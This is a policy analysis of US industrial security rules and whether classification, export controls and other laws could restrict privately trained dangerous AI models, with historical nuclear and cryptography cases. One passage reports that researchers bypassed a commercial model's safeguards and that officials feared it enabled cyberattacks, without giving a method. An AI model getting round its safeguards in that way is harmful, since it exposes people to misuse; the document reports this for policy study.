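# Industrial security for frontier AI: how private firms do classified work, and whether the same rules could govern AI developers

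## How private firms do secret work for the US government

Industrial security is the set of rules a government uses to protect its secrets when private firms hold or create them. In the United States, these rules cover more than 12,500 company sites and about a million workers, who design and build most of the country's secret aircraft, satellites and weapons. The rules are also a possible template for governing an AI company that has trained a model too dangerous to release. Whether the template would fit depends in large part on how the rules normally work, when a firm builds something secret because the government asked for it.

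A secret in the legal sense is information that a government official has formally classified. Executive Order 13526, the presidential order behind the system, allows three levels, based on the harm the official expects from disclosure: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The official must be able to identify or describe that damage. Under the text of the order on GovInfo, an official in significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one, and agencies may not add other labels unless a statute provides for them. The order dates from 2009 and remains in force. In August 2026, Michael Thomas, director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification, described the same three levels in ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for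 Declassification Decisions* (2026). Some information has additional access restrictions. Intelligence sources and methods have their own access system, and an agency can set up a "special access program" for a project that it thinks the ordinary levels don't protect well enough.

The government gives so much of this work to companies because it manufactures very little itself. The engineers and production lines for a fighter or a spy satellite are in industry, and contractors run even the nuclear weapons laboratories, which the Department of Energy owns. These companies need classified information to do the work, and a regulation, 32 CFR Part 117, governs how they protect it. Under this regulation, called the NISP rule after the National Industrial Security Program, classified information should be as safe with a contractor as it would be inside the executive branch. eCFR's *National Industrial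 Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the government's online edition of the rule, also gives the programme the aim of promoting the country's economic and technological interests, and treats redundant or unnecessary security requirements as harmful to those interests.

### The programme and the agencies that run it

Before 1993, various federal agencies ran their own industrial security programmes, so a firm with several government customers could face several sets of rules. In January of that year, President George H. W. Bush signed Executive Order 12829 to replace these programmes with a single National Industrial Security Program (NISP), as the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, describes in *Industrial Security* (2026). The Defense Department wrote the working rules into an operating manual, the NISPOM, and bound firms to it through their security agreements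 with the government. In December 2020 the department made the manual a federal regulation, which gave it the force of law, and firms had six months from 24 February 2021 to comply. Another revision may follow, as minutes from March 2026 show industry members proposing a modernised "NISP 2.0" at NISPPAC (2026), the committee where government and industry discuss the programme.

Five agencies share responsibility for cleared firms, and the Department of Defense has by far the largest share. The Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission protect nuclear secrets, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence protects intelligence sources and methods. The Department of Homeland Security runs a programme that shares classified information about cyber threats with companies such as banks and power plants. The *32 CFR Part 2004 National Industrial Security Directive* (2018),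 which tells agencies how to run the industrial security programme, added Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence's office to the list. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which issued the directive, oversees policy but does not grant clearances.

In practice, most firms deal with one office, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which the Defense Department formed in 2019 by merging three older bodies. DCSA decides whether a company may have access to classified information, inspects it afterwards, and approves the computers it uses for classified material. It does this for the Defense Department and 35 other agencies, and GAO reports that it oversees an estimated 90 to 95 percent of all US classified contracts. It also investigates the backgrounds of people who need clearances or sensitive government jobs. DCSA (2025) reports more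 than 2.6 million completed investigations in fiscal 2025.

GAO's April 2026 report gives the newest count of cleared facilities, "more than 12,500", a little below the roughly 13,000 that DCSA (2025) gave for fiscal 2024. A facility here generally means a site, and a large contractor has many. DCSA's home page, *America's Gatekeeper*, lists over 10,000 cleared companies. GAO also repeats an agency figure of 5,500 secret computer systems, but a DCSA official told NISPPAC in March 2026 that about 4,550 were active after staff had purged duplicate entries, so the lower figure looks more accurate.

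A current official total for contractor staff with clearances is harder to find. The closest figure is the number of industry employees enrolled in continuous vetting, the automated record checks that are replacing periodic reinvestigation. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reported in September that this number was about 948,000, citing Tom Giancoli, a DCSA branch chief. It is a proxy, since a person can be enrolled without currently doing secret work.

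### One contract from award to close

Suppose the Air Force wants a new radar receiver whose operating frequencies are Secret, and a company that has never done classified work wants to build it. Most of what follows comes from the NISP rule, as published on eCFR.

A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company for a clearance, on the ground that it needs access to secrets for a particular piece of work. The company cannot apply on its own. DCSA then examines its ownership and leading managers and, if satisfied, grants a facility clearance, an official finding that the company as a legal entity may have access to classified information. This may have to happen before the Air Force awards the contract, because the rule covers bids and negotiations as well as the work, and a bidder may need secret details to write a sensible bid. Newcomers do get stuck at the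 sponsorship stage. DCSA told NISPPAC in March 2026 that it was drafting a handbook to reduce the rework and rejection of sponsorship packages.

The contract comes with a contract security classification specification, usually on Defense Department form DD 254, in which the Air Force identifies the specific elements of the work that are secret. For the radar, the operating frequencies might be Secret while the housing, the power supply and the price are open to anyone. The company can offer advice on this document, but the Air Force decides. If the engineers think it has classified too much, they can challenge it in writing, ask the overseeing agency for help after 60 days without an answer, and appeal to an interagency panel after 120 days. The panel is unlikely to rule quickly. According to Thomas's account for ISOO, it had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, including requests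 from the public, and over half were there because an agency had missed a deadline.

The company also needs people who are allowed to see the frequencies. Before an engineer can see them, the government must grant a personnel clearance, an official finding that the person may be trusted with information up to a given level, and the engineer must sign a nondisclosure agreement. Whoever holds the information must also decide that the engineer's work requires it. This last condition is called need to know, and it stops a cleared colleague on another project from opening the file. The company appoints a senior manager who answers for security and cannot delegate that accountability, a facility security officer who runs security day to day, and an official who watches for insider threats. One person can do the last two jobs.

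Once work begins, the engineers constantly produce new classified documents, but only a government official with written authority can make the original decision to classify information. The engineers do derivative classification, which means carrying existing classifications over into new documents. For example, a test report that restates a Secret frequency must carry the Secret marking of its source. It must also identify the source and the person who applied the marking, and give the date or event for declassification. Portions of a document carry their own markings, so readers can tell which paragraphs are secret.

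A company needs separate approval to store classified documents. As ISOO states in its directive, a finding that a company may have access to secrets "does not convey authority to store classified information". Some cleared sites never hold any, and their employees see classified material only in government buildings or at another contractor's premises. Top Secret material has stricter controls. Unless its overseers direct otherwise, the company must number each item, take an inventory every year and have two authorised people carry out any destruction. These rules are somewhat relaxed for files on approved computers.

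DCSA inspects facilities, usually but not always with notice. Defense Department guidance sets a baseline of one review every 12 or 18 months, but many sites must wait longer. By GAO's figures, DCSA carried out just over 4,600 reviews in fiscal 2025, and at that pace it would need about 2.7 years to review 12,500 facilities. Sites that hold no classified material probably explain part of the gap. Thin staffing may explain some of the rest, since DCSA had only 479 people working on industrial security that year. It had set up a centre in 2019 partly to relieve its regional staff, but participants in all 12 focus groups that GAO held with those staff reported problems at the centre, including insufficient staffing.

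Between visits, the company must inspect itself at least once a year, and its senior manager certifies in writing that it has done so. It must also report any loss or suspected compromise of a secret. In fiscal 2025, DCSA documented 815 violations, a term covering lapses that could reasonably have led to loss or compromise. One kind is the data spill, where classified information turns up on an unclassified computer. A company can lose its clearance if it has serious weaknesses.

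After delivering the receiver to the Air Force, the company returns the information that the government supplied or that the contract required it to deliver. Unless the Air Force objects, the company may keep copies for two years under the original specification. To keep them longer, it needs a new specification and a finding by the Air Force that the company still needs the copies. The company's security staff debrief the engineers who no longer need access, and those engineers must keep the information secret even after the job ends.

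### Where an AI developer would fit

Every step of that contract depends on a customer. The Air Force wanted the receiver, paid for it, decided which facts about it were secret, and took it away at the end. An AI company that trains a dangerous model may have no customer to do these things.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone with a copy can run it. Some developers keep the weights on computers they control and let customers use the model over the internet, so they can still add safeguards, cut off a user or withdraw the model. Others publish the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall them afterward. A model might be safe enough to offer on the company's own computers but far too dangerous to publish. Theft of private weights comes close to publishing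 them, since the thief can run the model without the company's safeguards and pass it on.

Frontier developers can meet government secrecy in two situations. In the first, a developer supplies a commercial model for officials to use on a classified network, and the secrets are the documents officials feed into it and the answers that come back. Existing rules handle this reasonably well, since the developer is then a contractor much like the radar company. It gets harder if the developer trains the model further on classified documents, because the new weights might then contain secrets. In the second situation, the secret is the developer's own model, which it trained with private money and which no agency ordered. The danger is that anyone who has the model could use it for things like breaking into computer networks. A facility clearance for the first situation doesn't cover the second,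 so industrial security rules would still leave a cleared developer free to publish the weights of its best commercial model.

An arms maker may design, build and test a secret missile, but its employees risk prison if they pass the plans to an outsider. Similar rules, if they could be applied to frontier AI, would let a developer train and study a dangerous model but bar it from spreading the model. Current policy is much less strict. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to a model 30 days before its release. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Early access gives officials time to prepare for a release but does not prevent it.

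The missile comparison is also imprecise. An arms maker's buyer pays for secrecy in the price, whereas a developer that cannot release a model may have nobody to sell it to. Someone who steals a missile's plans must still build the missile, while stolen model weights are the finished product. It is also doubtful whether the government can classify something it neither owns nor ordered.

The example developer is an invented company, used here to put numbers on these problems. It is a US frontier developer with 4,000 staff and offices in San Francisco and London. To do their jobs, 800 of the staff need access to unreleased model weights, and 400 of them are not US citizens. A foreign state fund holds 12 percent of the voting shares. The company has used private money to train a model that it considers too dangerous to release.

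The existing programme could easily handle a company of the example developer's size. Clearing all 800 people would add less than a tenth of one percent to the 948,000 contractor employees already in continuous vetting, and the company's two sites would join the existing 12,500. Its staff, locations and investors would be harder to accommodate. The radar company could hire citizens, keep the work in the United States and choose its investors with the Air Force in mind, but the example developer had made all of those choices before anyone suggested that its product might be secret.

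## Whether the government can make a privately trained model secret

Industrial security rules protect classified information, so they would bind the example developer only if an official could classify something the company holds. Under the ordinary system, an official almost certainly could not classify a model that a company trained with its own money for its own purposes. Other laws let the government restrict private technology without classifying it, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used one of them to cut off access to two commercial AI models. Congress did not have model weights in mind when it wrote these laws, and each covers only part of the problem.

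### The ownership test

Under Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information*, which Obama issued in 2009, the government can classify information only if four conditions hold. An official with written authority must make the decision. The government must own or control the information, have produced it, or have had someone else produce it. The information must fall into a category listed in the order, such as weapons systems or intelligence methods. Finally, the official must expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to describe the damage.

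A dangerous model could meet most of these conditions. One category covers scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and another covers the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure, so a model that finds unknown flaws in power-grid software would fit. Describing the damage would not be hard either. The obstacle is ownership, because the example developer designed its model, hired the staff and paid for the computing, and no agency asked for any of it. The order includes the ownership condition in its definition of "information", so weights that fail it fall outside the order altogether.

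The order does not define "under the control of", the vaguest phrase in the test. An official might argue that the government controls a model once it can forbid the model's export, or once government testers have a copy. But that reading would let the government classify almost anything it regulates, so the ownership condition would exclude very little.

The order also bars officials from classifying basic research that has no clear relation to national security, and from using classification to restrain competition. The research limit would protect a paper on why large neural networks learn. It would give less protection to a model's weights, which are a finished product, and an official could easily argue that a model that breaks into computer networks bears on national security.

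The NISP rule has a provision for information that a contractor develops outside any classified contract. A company that believes its information may need classification must protect it as though it were classified, mark it as awaiting a decision, and send it to the interested agency. Under the order, the agency then has 30 days to decide. But the rule as published on eCFR adds a condition that the order lacks. The information is eligible only if it incorporates classified information that the contractor had already received, and the government must also own, control or have commissioned at least part of it. The example developer's weights meet neither requirement. If the company held a facility clearance, it might have to protect the model as classified for a month while an agency decided, and the agency would then have to reply that it could not classify the model. A company without a clearance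 would not have to protect the model during that month, because the rule binds only firms that the government has cleared or given access to classified information.

Officials can, however, classify what they themselves learn about a model. The June 2026 executive order on advanced AI has the National Security Agency assess models through a classified process, as Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes. The agency could test the example developer's model and classify its findings as Top Secret, and the company would remain as free as before to publish the weights.

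### A contract the developer signs

The government can pass the ownership test most simply by paying for the model. If the Defense Department commissions a model or buys the weights outright, an official can classify the weights, and the developer is in the same position as any other defence contractor. A contract can also restrict a developer without classification. In return for money or computing power, the company might promise not to publish the weights or not to offer the model abroad.

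A contract binds only the company that signs it, and only to the terms it accepted. Suppose the Air Force paid the example developer to train a copy of its model further on secret documents. An official could classify the new version, but the original weights would still belong to the company because it finished them before the contract began. The company could also refuse the contract.

Consent has one large legal advantage, since people can sign away a right to publish. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a secrecy agreement against a former CIA officer who published a book without submitting it for review. The government took his profits, although it did not claim the book contained classified information.

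### Restricted Data

A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, covers nuclear information regardless of who owns it. The Act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or on the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that officials have removed from the category. A history of classification published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes this Act and its 1946 predecessor as the only US statutes to establish a programme to restrict the spread of information. Obama's order leaves Restricted Data to the Act.

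The definition does not mention who produced the data, so a physicist who works out a bomb design at home has, on the face of the statute, created a secret. Lawyers therefore call such information "born secret." The Act also binds people who have never signed a secrecy agreement. Someone who discloses Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation faces up to ten years in prison, and the government can ask a court to block the disclosure in advance.

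The Act gives the Energy Department authority over Restricted Data across the whole government, and the department's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) implements this authority. Its procedure for private work is more cautious than the phrase "born secret" implies. In the text current to January 2025, reproduced in FindLaw's *Can information generated by private entities*, the department "may" classify privately generated information. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can do so, in writing, and the department must announce the decision in the Federal Register without revealing details. According to Secrecy News, the department has classified private work on uranium enrichment at least twice.

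Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* argues that a language model giving instructions for building a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, and that the government could subpoena the developer to examine the outputs. It also argues that there is a high chance of liability even when the model only assembles the answer from public sources. That seems too confident, because the main precedent is a single trial-court ruling on a magazine article, and the law's criminal provisions depend on what the person disclosing the data intends or has reason to believe. A developer that tried hard to block such answers would have a fair defence.

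It is less clear whether the weights themselves could be Restricted Data. An official could argue that a file contains a bomb design if anyone who runs it can get the design out, much as an encrypted document still contains its text. The developer could reply that the file stores no such document, and that the model works out an answer only when someone asks. Even if the official won, the result would be narrow, because a model that is dangerous for its ability to break into computer networks has nothing to do with atomic weapons. A developer could also try to escape the Act by removing nuclear information from the training data.

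### A secrecy order on a patent application

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers inventions in which the government has no property interest, but only after someone applies for a patent. The Patent and Trademark Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If the head of an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the office must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent. In peacetime the order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it each year as long as the agency asks.

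While the order is in force, the inventor may not publish or disclose the invention without permission, and a wilful breach can bring a fine and up to two years in prison. After a breach, the office can also treat the invention as abandoned, and the inventor then loses any right to a patent. The inventor can appeal the order to the Secretary of Commerce and can claim compensation from the government for damage it causes. An inventor who has made something in the United States also needs a licence to apply for a patent abroad any earlier than six months after applying at home, so a firm can't easily avoid the review by going to a foreign office first.

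If the example developer applied for a patent on a new training method, the government could stop it from describing the method to anyone outside the company. The government could not restrict the weights in the same way, because a patent application describes how an invention works and doesn't need to include billions of trained numbers. A company can also keep its methods from competitors by treating them as trade secrets instead of applying for a patent. The Act therefore works best on inventors who want a patent enough to disclose their work to the government, and a developer with a dangerous model has little reason to do that.

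### The export-control letter of June 2026

The Commerce Department restricts exports of civilian technology that has military uses, through rules called the Export Administration Regulations. These rules apply to what private companies make and sell, whether or not the government owns it. They cover shipments abroad and also "deemed exports", in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. The law treats such a release as an export to that person's country. The department can also require a single company to get a licence by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public rulemaking. It has used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

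On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two products the company had released three days earlier. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either product to any country or releasing it to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented.

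The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters (2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), by contrast, described a narrow technique that exposed a few minor, previously known flaws. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the single piece of attack code in the Amazon report. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but they were specific, while the letter had given no details of the government's concern.

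The order covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Because Anthropic had built its service without asking customers their nationality, a rule about who may receive a technology led to a worldwide shutdown.

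Anthropic's foreign staff also lost access, which could have kept some of the people best able to repair the safeguards from working on them. A second letter on 26 June exempted these employees, certain trusted partners and the partners' foreign staff from the licence requirement, but only for Mythos 5. On paper, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could then use Mythos 5 without a licence but still needed one for the other version, which had more safeguards.

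The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and the models returned the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reports that the department told Anthropic by letter that it no longer needed a licence for either model, including for deemed exports. According to the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick wrote that this followed Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively, among other commitments. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It had also promised the government early access to major new models, quick notice of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. The letter that imposed the controls had worked as a bargaining tool, but it created no standing rule, and officials could send another at any time.

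#### Whether the letter was lawful

Lawyers doubted the letter mainly because of its breadth. One of the two provisions that the department cited concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, which is a strange basis for a licence requirement that also covered civilians in Canada. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Either provision could apply to a customer only if using a model over the internet counted as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which would probably have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

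The same difficulty arises with foreign customers inside the United States. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and a customer who types a question sees neither the weights nor the code. The department might answer that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a vast number of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive, because the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it.

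A narrower argument is that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they contain information needed to develop an item already under export control. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) takes this view and points out that testing a model's weapons knowledge could release controlled information to the tester. But an argument about individual answers can't easily justify a ban on a whole model, and the June letter did not rely on it.

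Export law fits a model's weights better than it fits access to the model. Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay both treat weights as the technology itself, so giving a foreign national a copy would probably count as a release. A rule issued in January 2025 put some weights on the export control list, but the Trump administration stopped enforcing it that May. The department would still have to show that the weights are necessary for developing, producing or using some item, and Mayer Brown notes that the June letter named no such item.

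The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Legion argued that the order exceeded the export control statute, according to MLex's summary, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The department lifted the controls a week later, which left little for a judge to block. Such suits are also hard to win because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge agencies.

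#### What a letter would mean for the example developer

A letter limited to weights would bind the example developer even though it had paid for everything itself. The company would need licences for the foreign nationals among its 800 staff with access to the weights. That would be up to 400 people, minus any permanent residents, whom the regulations do not count as foreign persons. The company would also need a licence to send the weights to its London office.

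But the letter would not make the weights secret. The company could still give a copy to any American in the United States, with or without a security clearance. Whether it could publish the weights is less clear. The regulations exempt software that is already widely available to the public, so the company might argue that the weights were no longer subject to control once it had published them. The department would reply that uploading them was itself an export that needed a licence. The June dispute did not test this, because Anthropic had kept its weights private.

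### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Under its best-known power, a company must accept a contract that the president considers necessary and fill it ahead of others. The president can also allocate materials and services, fund new production, and demand information from companies. President Trump invoked the Act in 2026 to secure supplies of a weedkiller and of phosphorus (Ballotpedia, *Promoting the National Defense by Ensuring an Adequate Supply of Elemental Phosphorus*, 2026).

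These powers are well suited to giving the government access to a model. Officials could order the example developer to serve the Defense Department before its other customers, or to report how it trained the model and its test results. In a 2023 order, President Biden used the information-gathering power to require developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

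The Act gives the government no general power to impose secrecy, so it does not clearly let the government stop the company from giving the model to others. The closest power is allocation, and a government lawyer might argue that the president could use it to allocate the model only to approved users. However, to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, that it is essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. The scarcity finding would be hard to make for a dangerous model, because anyone with the weights can copy them at almost no cost, and the concern is that too many copies will exist.

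The government could also try combining the two routes, using the Act to compel a contract for a new version of the model and then classifying that version as something produced for the government. This might work for the new version, but the company would still have its earlier weights.

### A new statute

Congress could remove the ownership problem by defining a class of AI information that the law protects no matter who creates it, as it did for nuclear weapons. A president could not do this alone. The June 2026 order expressly creates no mandatory licensing, and Just Security's article on that order argues that courts would quickly block any permit scheme without a basis in statute. Rozenshtein concludes that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to set the standards and the process. Anthropic supported a statutory power to block unsafe releases even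 as it objected to the June letter.

The hard part would be defining which models the law covers. Nuclear law names a few materials and devices, and a physicist usually knows when work comes close to what it covers, even though the exact limits are disputed. A general-purpose model uses the same weights to write poems and find software flaws, and a model considered dangerous one year may seem ordinary the next, once many others can match it. A definition based on computing power would be easy to apply but would miss efficient models. One based on tested abilities would track the danger more closely, but developers would learn only after training whether they were covered. Congress would also have to decide whether to pay companies whose models it made secret, as the Invention Secrecy Act does for inventors.

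Two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, which would amend the Homeland Security Act and place new duties on certain frontier developers, as Yona reports in *Bipartisan Bill Seeks 'Kill Switch' for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident* (2026). It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model after a catastrophic incident, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Such an order can stop a model on the company's own computers, but it does not affect copies that the company has already published.

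### The constitutional objection

Imposing secrecy without the developer's agreement may conflict with the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that forbid publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two cases about technical information are more similar to a dispute over model weights, but neither produced a final ruling from a higher court.

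In March 1979 the government asked a federal judge in Wisconsin to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had worked out the design from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data even if each piece was public, and that technical information of this kind did not deserve the protection given to political speech. The magazine replied that there was no secret left to protect, and that readers needed the facts to judge nuclear policy.

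In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren forbade a magazine to publish an article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide to building a hydrogen bomb, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner, and that a mistake in allowing publication could never be undone. He distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers because those were historical and no statute had authorised the government to stop their publication. The injunction lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from another amateur researcher with much the same information. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article in November.

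*Progressive* helps the government if a danger is grave and Congress has passed a specific statute. But it is one trial judge's preliminary ruling, and no appeals court reviewed it. The injunction also became useless as soon as somebody else published, as would an injunction against an AI developer if a rival released a comparable model.

In the other case, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, called Snuffle. The State Department told him that it was a munition and that he would need an export licence. He sued in 1995, and the district court held that source code is speech. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed by two votes to one that the licensing rules, which the Commerce Department had by then taken over, were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The majority reasoned that programmers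 use source code to explain ideas to each other, and that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline for a final decision and no meaningful review by a court.

The government replied that it was concerned with what the code did, not what it expressed. Unlike a recipe, which needs a cook, encryption software will scramble messages for someone who understands nothing about it. The dissenting judge largely agreed. The full appeals court then withdrew the panel's decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. A district judge dismissed what remained of the suit in 2003. *Bernstein* is therefore influential but not binding. In 2000 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, also held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it accepted that the government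 may have good reasons to regulate it.

The government's argument would be stronger for model weights than it was for Snuffle. People write and read source code, but a training process produces weights, and nobody can read them as an explanation of anything. The *Bernstein* panel expressly left object code undecided, and weights resemble object code more than source code. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and a court might well treat that as part of scientific communication. Unlike code or weights, a paper explaining how a developer trained its model would plainly be speech, so a law that made both the paper and the weights secret would be easier to attack than one that covered only the weights.

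The procedural part of the *Bernstein* ruling may matter more. It would apply to weights if a court gave them any First Amendment protection. The June letter was open to the same criticism as the rules in *Bernstein*, because officials announced no standard for what made a model too dangerous. A statute with a narrow definition, short deadlines and prompt review by a judge would have a much better chance of surviving a court challenge.

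The table compares the routes on the assumption that the example developer has trained its model with private money and has no government contract.

| Route | Whom it binds | What triggers it | What it forbids | Does it reach the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The company that signs | The company's agreement | Whatever the terms forbid, plus disclosure of anything classified under it | Yes, if the company sells them or accepts limits on them |
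| Restricted Data | Anyone who has the data | Nuclear content, with a written decision by the Energy Department for private work | Disclosing the data to people without authority to have it | Doubtful, and only for nuclear content |
| Secrecy order | The applicant and others who know of the order | A patent application | Disclosing the invention | Hardly ever, since applications need not contain weights |
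| Export-control letter | The company that receives it | A Commerce Department finding of risk | Unlicensed export, or release to foreign persons | Probably, but Americans in the United States can still have copies |
| Defense Production Act | Companies that the president directs | A national defence need | Putting other customers ahead of the government | It can obtain a model but probably cannot keep it secret |
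| New statute | Whomever Congress names | The definition that Congress adopts | Possibly publication, transfer or use | Yes, if it survives a First Amendment challenge |

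## When secrecy reached privately funded research in nuclear science and cryptography

The US government has imposed secrecy on privately funded research several times, mostly in nuclear science and cryptography. Nuclear firms usually complied because they could not build or sell anything without government permission. Cryptographers needed no permission to work, and most attempts to restrain them failed within a few years. In late 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, reportedly asked three AI companies to pause research on code-breaking. Those companies are large and depend on officials' goodwill, much as the nuclear firms did, but their findings are mathematical, and a rival abroad could make the same discoveries.

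### Access permits and private centrifuges

Before 1954 the federal government had a near-monopoly on nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let private companies own reactors, but much of what a reactor designer needed to know was still Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the weapons programme and also regulated civilian nuclear power, therefore issued permits that let companies read secret data for their own commercial purposes, without a government contract. The AEC's *12th report* records a rise in both requests for this access and applications to build and run nuclear plants.

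Applicants for access to most Confidential data had to show only a potential use for it in their business, trade or profession. The AEC set stricter tests for Secret data and for data on isotope separation, the process used to enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. Permit holders paid for their own research, and their staff needed clearances. The Energy Department inherited this system, and its permit rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) still defines "person" broadly to include individuals, companies, private institutions and state governments.

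The permits let companies use government secrets, but a company that used them well would soon produce new ones. This became a problem with the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre richer in the lighter isotope needed for reactors and bombs. Centrifuges use far less electricity than the enormous plants the United States then relied on, so a country could hide them more easily.

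The Atomic Energy Commission learned from a project it funded how easy centrifuges were to build. It hired Union Carbide to develop a centrifuge from a Soviet design, to judge the technology's economics and the danger of its spread. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, a team of no more than 15 people learned to make all the parts and ran a chain of centrifuges within 15 months.

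By then the US was trying to persuade its allies to keep centrifuge technology secret as well. Secretary of State Christian Herter led much of this effort, although AEC chairman John McCone at first doubted that classification was a good idea. The negotiations leaked, and *The New York Times* reported them on its front page on 11 October 1960. The National Security Archive notes that this story and other press coverage made the centrifuge's potential better known around the world.

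Several American companies funded their own centrifuge research during the 1960s, working under AEC security rules. In 1967 the AEC told them to stop, because it feared that wider private work would help other countries get the bomb. From then on it let only firms it had chosen develop centrifuges. A company that had paid for its own research could not use the results commercially, and its best hope of continuing was to become an AEC contractor.

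The ban did not apply in Europe. In August 1970 Physics Today's *DuBridge Discusses Science Budget, Support and Organization* reported that Dutch, French and German groups were going ahead with commercial development while the AEC restricted it in the United States. West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain later ran centrifuges on an industrial scale through a joint company, Urenco. In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home, and Pakistan used them in its weapons programme.

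The ban on private American work therefore gave the Europeans a commercial lead without keeping the technology away from Pakistan. But the wider policy did not fail completely. Few countries have built centrifuge plants even now, and most governments would accept substantial lost business to delay the spread of nuclear weapons by ten or fifteen years. The secrecy depended on the firm with the weakest security in any country that had the technology, and the AEC could inspect only American firms.

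### KMS Fusion and its private secret laboratory

KMS was a company in Ann Arbor, Michigan, whose founder, Kip Siegel, wanted to produce fusion energy with private money. Its part-time technical director, Keith Brueckner, was a physicist at the University of California. He had an idea for a fusion reactor in which lasers would compress a tiny pellet of fuel until its atoms fused. A hydrogen bomb also works by compressing fusion fuel, so the idea was militarily sensitive as well as commercially interesting.

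In November 1969 Brueckner filed nine patent applications, and the AEC promptly classified them as Secret Restricted Data. The government had declassified its own research on controlled fusion in 1958, but the AEC still classified anything with a possible military application. The AEC let Brueckner continue his theoretical calculations, but he could not discuss the technical content. He told Physics Today only that he had found a new way of containing and releasing fusion energy.

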